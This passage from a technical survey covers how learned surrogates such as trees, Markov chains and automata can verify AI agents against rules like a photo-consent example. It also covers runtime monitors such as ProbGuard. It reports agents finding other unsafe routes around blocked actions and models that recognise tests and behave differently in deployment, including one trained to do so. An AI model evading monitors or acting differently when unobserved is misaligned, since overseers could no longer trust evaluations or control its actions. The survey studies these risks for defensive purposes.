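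RNN-ProVe also has a narrower scope than an automaton with an environment model. Its percentages count every accepted hidden state equally, however often it occurs, so 1.42% is not the share of runs with a violation. Measuring rare violations requires very large samples, and the result for the largest grid could not establish an upper limit of 1%. The classifier also depends on what happened during training. If no recipient ever withdrew consent, it may reject the hidden states that follow a withdrawal, and the test would leave out the cases that matter most for the photo rule.

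### Choosing a route

For a small, known environment, it is best to query the network in every state, which gives the probability of a violation without a surrogate. If nobody has trained a network yet, it may be simpler to compute a small tree directly from the environment model and deploy it.

A large simulator usually has too many states for this. One could check the network in a smaller version of the environment, but the result may not hold in the full one. In the weight-space study, language models wrote six networks for a transport task with two jobs, and only four of them were also certain to complete three jobs. If the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, training a tree and deploying it is worth trying. Otherwise, simulating the network gives the best estimate of how often it breaks the rule, and a surrogate can help find rare failures to replay.

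If the network has to stay in use, exact conversion and branch and bound are options when it is small and has few inputs. If the network has memory, RNN-ProVe can test individual situations. A shield may be simpler than any of these. Gross used one only during training, but the delivery robot could keep one in deployment to change "go" to "wait" whenever the sensor reports a pedestrian. If the robot can always stop in time, it would enter an occupied crossing on at most about 0.2% of trips, whatever the network chooses. A shield works only for rules whose predicates it can compute, so it would help less with consent.

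If a regulator needs to know why a system acts as it does, the best choice is a small tree that controls the system directly, because the tree's tests are the reasons for its actions. Vos and Verwer show a cart-pole tree with four leaves that is easy to put into words. For example, it pushes left if the pole leans left and is turning further left. The drone trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* are far larger, but a single decision still involves at most 15 tests.

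If the network stays in control, those tests explain only the surrogate. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains a ReLU network without a surrogate, using the fact that the network is exactly linear within each region of inputs. An engineer can therefore calculate how much the pedestrian score and the distance each contributed to a decision to go. With camera images, the same calculation would only give the regulator a weight for each pixel.

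## Automata and Markov chains learned from language-model agents

Most methods of compensating for an imperfect surrogate fail when the policy is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a company's database. Its state is the whole text of a conversation, so nobody can list the states and query the model in each one. The model is also far too large to convert into a tree. No complete environment model exists, because the environment includes websites, other programs and people who can write anything.

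Researchers record the steps a language-model agent takes, translate each step into one of a small number of symbols, and learn an automaton or a Markov chain from the resulting sequences. Each symbol stands for a tool call or a combination of predicates.

Suppose the delivery company also uses a language model to answer messages. The model can look up an order, ask the recipient for consent, and send someone the photo taken at the door. The ethical rule is that it must not send a photo until the recipient consents. A recorded run might become the sequence "ask, consent, look up, send", regardless of how the people worded their messages.

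In the earlier examples, the surrogate supplied the actions and a separate environment model predicted what happened next. A Markov chain learned from recorded runs combines the two, so its probability of a violation depends partly on how the recorded customers behaved. Estimating that probability for a different group of customers would require new recordings.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a chain to predict whether an agent is about to break a safety rule. In its main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so there are at most eight. Experts rule out the impossible ones.

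A program translates the recorded runs into these states and counts the transitions. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions out of the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so the estimated probability of this transition is 16.85%.

PRISM then computes, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches the unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt, though the agent can ignore the warning. With θ at 0.9, a predicted probability of 0.86 triggers a warning. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

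Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs of each task to learn the chains.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the run below θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the run below θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented more unsafe runs, but mainly because it kept the agent from carrying out its task.

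ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. The monitor gave a warning in all seven simulated scenarios that ended in a violation. With θ at 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one of them only 0.01 seconds before. That last warning would be useless, because computing a prediction takes about 0.1 seconds. With θ at 0.7 the longest warning time rose to almost 39 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

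### How certain is 31 out of 184?

The figure of 16.85% (31 of 184 cases) is an estimate. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, calculate intervals for such estimates from the Beta distribution, and their method gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 23% here. If an agent has ten opportunities to turn on the stove, the probability that it does so at least once is 72% at the lower end of this interval and 93% at the upper end. If the 184 cases came from only 30 runs, they are not independent, and the interval is probably too narrow.

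Rare events are harder to estimate. Thirty runs have a 74% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. To avoid probabilities of zero, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. The estimate becomes

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all transitions from state i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states.

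This correction can determine whether an agent passes. Suppose the recordings contain 20 decisions in the state "no consent yet", the agent never sends a photo, and four next states are possible. With the formula, the estimated probability of sending a photo is 1/24, or 4.2%, so the agent fails a limit of 1%. Without the correction, the estimate is zero and the agent passes. Twenty cases without a violation are compatible with any true violation rate up to about 14%, so the data support neither verdict.

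Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They used 30 runs, and say they were testing whether the monitor is useful, not certifying the chains. Even with enough runs, a margin of 0.1 would be far too wide to check a limit of 1%.

More runs also can't correct a poor choice of predicates, an error the guarantee doesn't cover. If no predicate records that a recipient has withdrawn consent, a million runs will produce a precise chain that still treats the recipient as willing.

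### Testing the Markov assumption

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. Suppose half of the recipients consent and half refuse. The agent then looks up the order and sends the photo only if the recipient consented, so it never breaks the rule. But in a chain with a single "look up" state, the agent sends a photo from that state half of the time, even after a refusal. The chain therefore has spurious violations in 25% of runs.

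The chain sends the right number of photos overall, so comparing totals would not expose the error. Tran-Truong and Le use two tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. The other test compares the chain with a more complicated one in which the next step depends on the last two states:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how well the simple and the complicated chain fit the recordings, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. The simple chain passes if the result is positive, which means the better fit of the complicated chain doesn't justify its extra parameters. The procedure accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

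Tran-Truong and Le tried the procedure on simulated runs. It accepted the chain for all 30 sets of runs generated by a simple chain. In another 15 sets, the next step depended on the last two states. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of these 15, while the AIC test rejected all of them. An agent's behavior can depend on much more than its last two steps, so a chain could pass both tests and still miss the effect of a refusal ten messages earlier.

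Tran-Truong and Le then used Markov chains with some added noise to simulate 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks. They fitted chains to half of the runs and compared them with the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the procedure can recover a chain where one exists, but they acknowledge that it does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

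### ATLAS

Alergia, the state-merging algorithm described earlier, can avoid the spurious violations in the photo example. It keeps two states with the same label separate if what follows them in the recorded traces differs, so the chain could have one "look up" state after consent and another after a refusal.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applied Alergia to a language-model agent that tests computer security. The agent tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs per machine and up to 20 turns per run. Because its commands and their outputs are too varied for a fixed list of symbols, a language model proposed categories, merged those with similar meanings and labelled every step.

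The resulting chains show habits that are hard to see in a single run. On one machine, after the agent discovered that it was allowed to run any command as administrator, it used that permission immediately in only 30% of cases; in the rest, it kept exploring first.

The chain for another machine had 57 states. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, about seven per state, so many of its probabilities must come from only a few cases. The chains were still accurate enough to be useful. A smaller model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts when a program used the chains to suggest one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not run a model checker on the chains, but plan to.

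Choosing symbols this way brings back the vocabulary problem for ethical rules. A category such as "read file" could cover both a system setting and somebody's private letters, and checking a privacy rule requires telling them apart. The same model also carried out the steps and labelled them. In an ethical check, it would be safer if people defined the categories that the rule mentions and a different model or a person assigned them.

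### Automata built from tool calls

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler construction. It turns each message into a symbol, usually the name of the tool the agent called. The automaton has a starting state and one state for each symbol, and each new symbol moves it to that symbol's state. Its transitions are the pairs of consecutive symbols that occurred in the recordings.

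Cho and colleagues built automata for 12 public datasets, covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. The automata had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build. They tested the automata by measuring how much of each new run an automaton could follow before it met an unknown transition. The average was at least 99.7% on every dataset. For eight of the datasets, they also shuffled the steps of real runs, and the automata rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled versions.

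An automaton whose state depends only on the latest symbol cannot enforce the photo rule. In both "consent, look up, send" and "refuse, look up, send", it is in the state "look up" when the agent sends the photo. If it accepts the first run, it also accepts the second, provided that in some recorded run the recipient refused and the agent then looked up the order. The three-state automaton that L\* learned for the consent rule avoids this problem because one of its states means "consent given".

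Cho and colleagues also delete every transition that occurred exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes accidental detours, but it could remove a violation too. If the agent sent a photo directly after a refusal only once in thousands of runs, the automaton would not contain that transition, and a model checker would miss the violation.

### One automaton for four models

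Three of the datasets come from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. They contain runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each kind of task, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of all four models, and it scored 1.000 on each model's runs.

This result is to be expected, because the automaton keeps nearly every transition that any of the models made and so should be able to follow all of them. A more informative test is to build an automaton from one model's runs and apply it to another model. The average scores were 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models used the tools in much the same order. Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model.

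Such an automaton cannot show that one model respects a rule and another does not. Suppose model A asks for consent before 99% of photos and model B before 60%. Both sometimes skip the question, so their automata can have the same transitions, and a model checker would then return the same verdict. Even if A always asked, a joint automaton learned from both models' runs would contain the violation because of B's. Separate automata could reveal that difference, but only if their symbols capture the violation and it falls within the few percent of behaviour that the models don't share.

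Detecting differences in how often the models do something requires transition probabilities, and the four models' probabilities did differ. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which runs would fail, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.877 on runs from the model they were trained on and 0.786 on runs from the others. The automata's structure alone was much less informative. On tau2-bench, the automata built from successful runs and from failed runs were identical.

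To compare two models on an ethical rule, one would therefore learn a separate Markov chain for each model, using the same tasks and enough cases where the rule matters. One would then compare the probabilities of a violation, along with their margins of error.

### Proofs about circuits inside a language model

Somani's work on transformer circuits starts from the model's internal calculations instead of its recorded behaviour. It is also unusually clear about which object each proof covers.

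The task is to choose the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one. A proof about the circuit for this task was too hard in a model the size of GPT-2, so Somani removed the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between calculations, and replaced two attention heads, which move information between words, with short programs. He then adjusted only the parts that carry the programs' output. The final circuit needed only one of the two programs.

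Somani proved that, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, this modified circuit always chooses the correct mark, ignores irrelevant content, needs each of its three connections, and keeps its choice when its final internal values change slightly. The whole check took 67 seconds. Somani explicitly does not claim that the original attention heads work like the programs, that the circuit is correct on other prompts, or that the proof covers the whole language model.

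Before installing the programs, Somani switched off the two attention heads, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it evidently had another way of doing the task. Similarly, even if someone proved that one circuit in the messaging agent always waits for consent, another part of the network could still cause the agent to send the photo without consent.

In a separate test, a short program agreed with a network on every example used to select the program. A solver then found a three-symbol input for which the program chose a double quotation mark and the network chose a single one.

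### Safety, reliability and ethical rules

None of these studies checked an ethical rule. ProbGuard's rules concern household hazards, traffic laws and collisions. Cho and colleagues predict failed tasks and, on one dataset, unsafe runs. Tran-Truong and Le measure reliability, *ATLAS* explains how an agent breaks into computers, and Somani's proofs are about punctuation. Some of the safety rules protect people, and a consent rule could have the same logical form. However, nobody has shown that its predicates would be accurate.

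In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims they assessed. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, so an automatically written consent rule could easily differ from the one intended.

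Blocking single actions is not enough either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. The agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. If a monitor blocks the "send photo" tool, the messaging agent might likewise describe the photo in an email.

### Do recorded runs represent deployment?

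Most of the recorded runs in these studies come from benchmarks and simulations, and recent models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell recordings of tests from recordings of real use. Given one recording of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

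*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) emphasises that recognising a test is different from saying so or acting on it. Evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. It also cites a study that added or removed statements about being tested from models' reasoning and found at most small effects on their answers.

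According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests does not reliably detect such recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few such remarks but states that models probably sometimes notice a test without mentioning it.

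A learned surrogate reproduces only the behaviour in its recordings. Suppose the messaging agent never sends a photo without consent during tests, but does so in 5% of real conversations. A chain learned from the test runs, without the correction for rare transitions, assigns violations zero probability. It would still match new test runs, so neither fresh test data nor the goodness-of-fit tests would reveal the problem. Adding more test runs would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, because the statistical guarantees cover only runs drawn from the same source as the recordings.

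The obvious remedy is to learn from deployment as well. ProbGuard learns its chains from runs recorded beforehand and keeps them fixed while the monitor is in use, but one could keep counting transitions during deployment and compare the results. If the agent sent a photo in none of 400 test cases where consent was missing, but in 20 of 400 such cases in deployment, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. It might still be due to the customers, since real people may push harder for a photo than simulated ones. To check, one could remove personal details from the real conversations, replay them as tests, and see whether the agent still sends the photos.

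This comparison detects violations only after they have affected people. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment that suggests a way to find them earlier. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. Recording runs with this kind of adjustment could give a more realistic surrogate, but the method requires access to the model's internals and may work less well on models that learned to recognise tests on their own.
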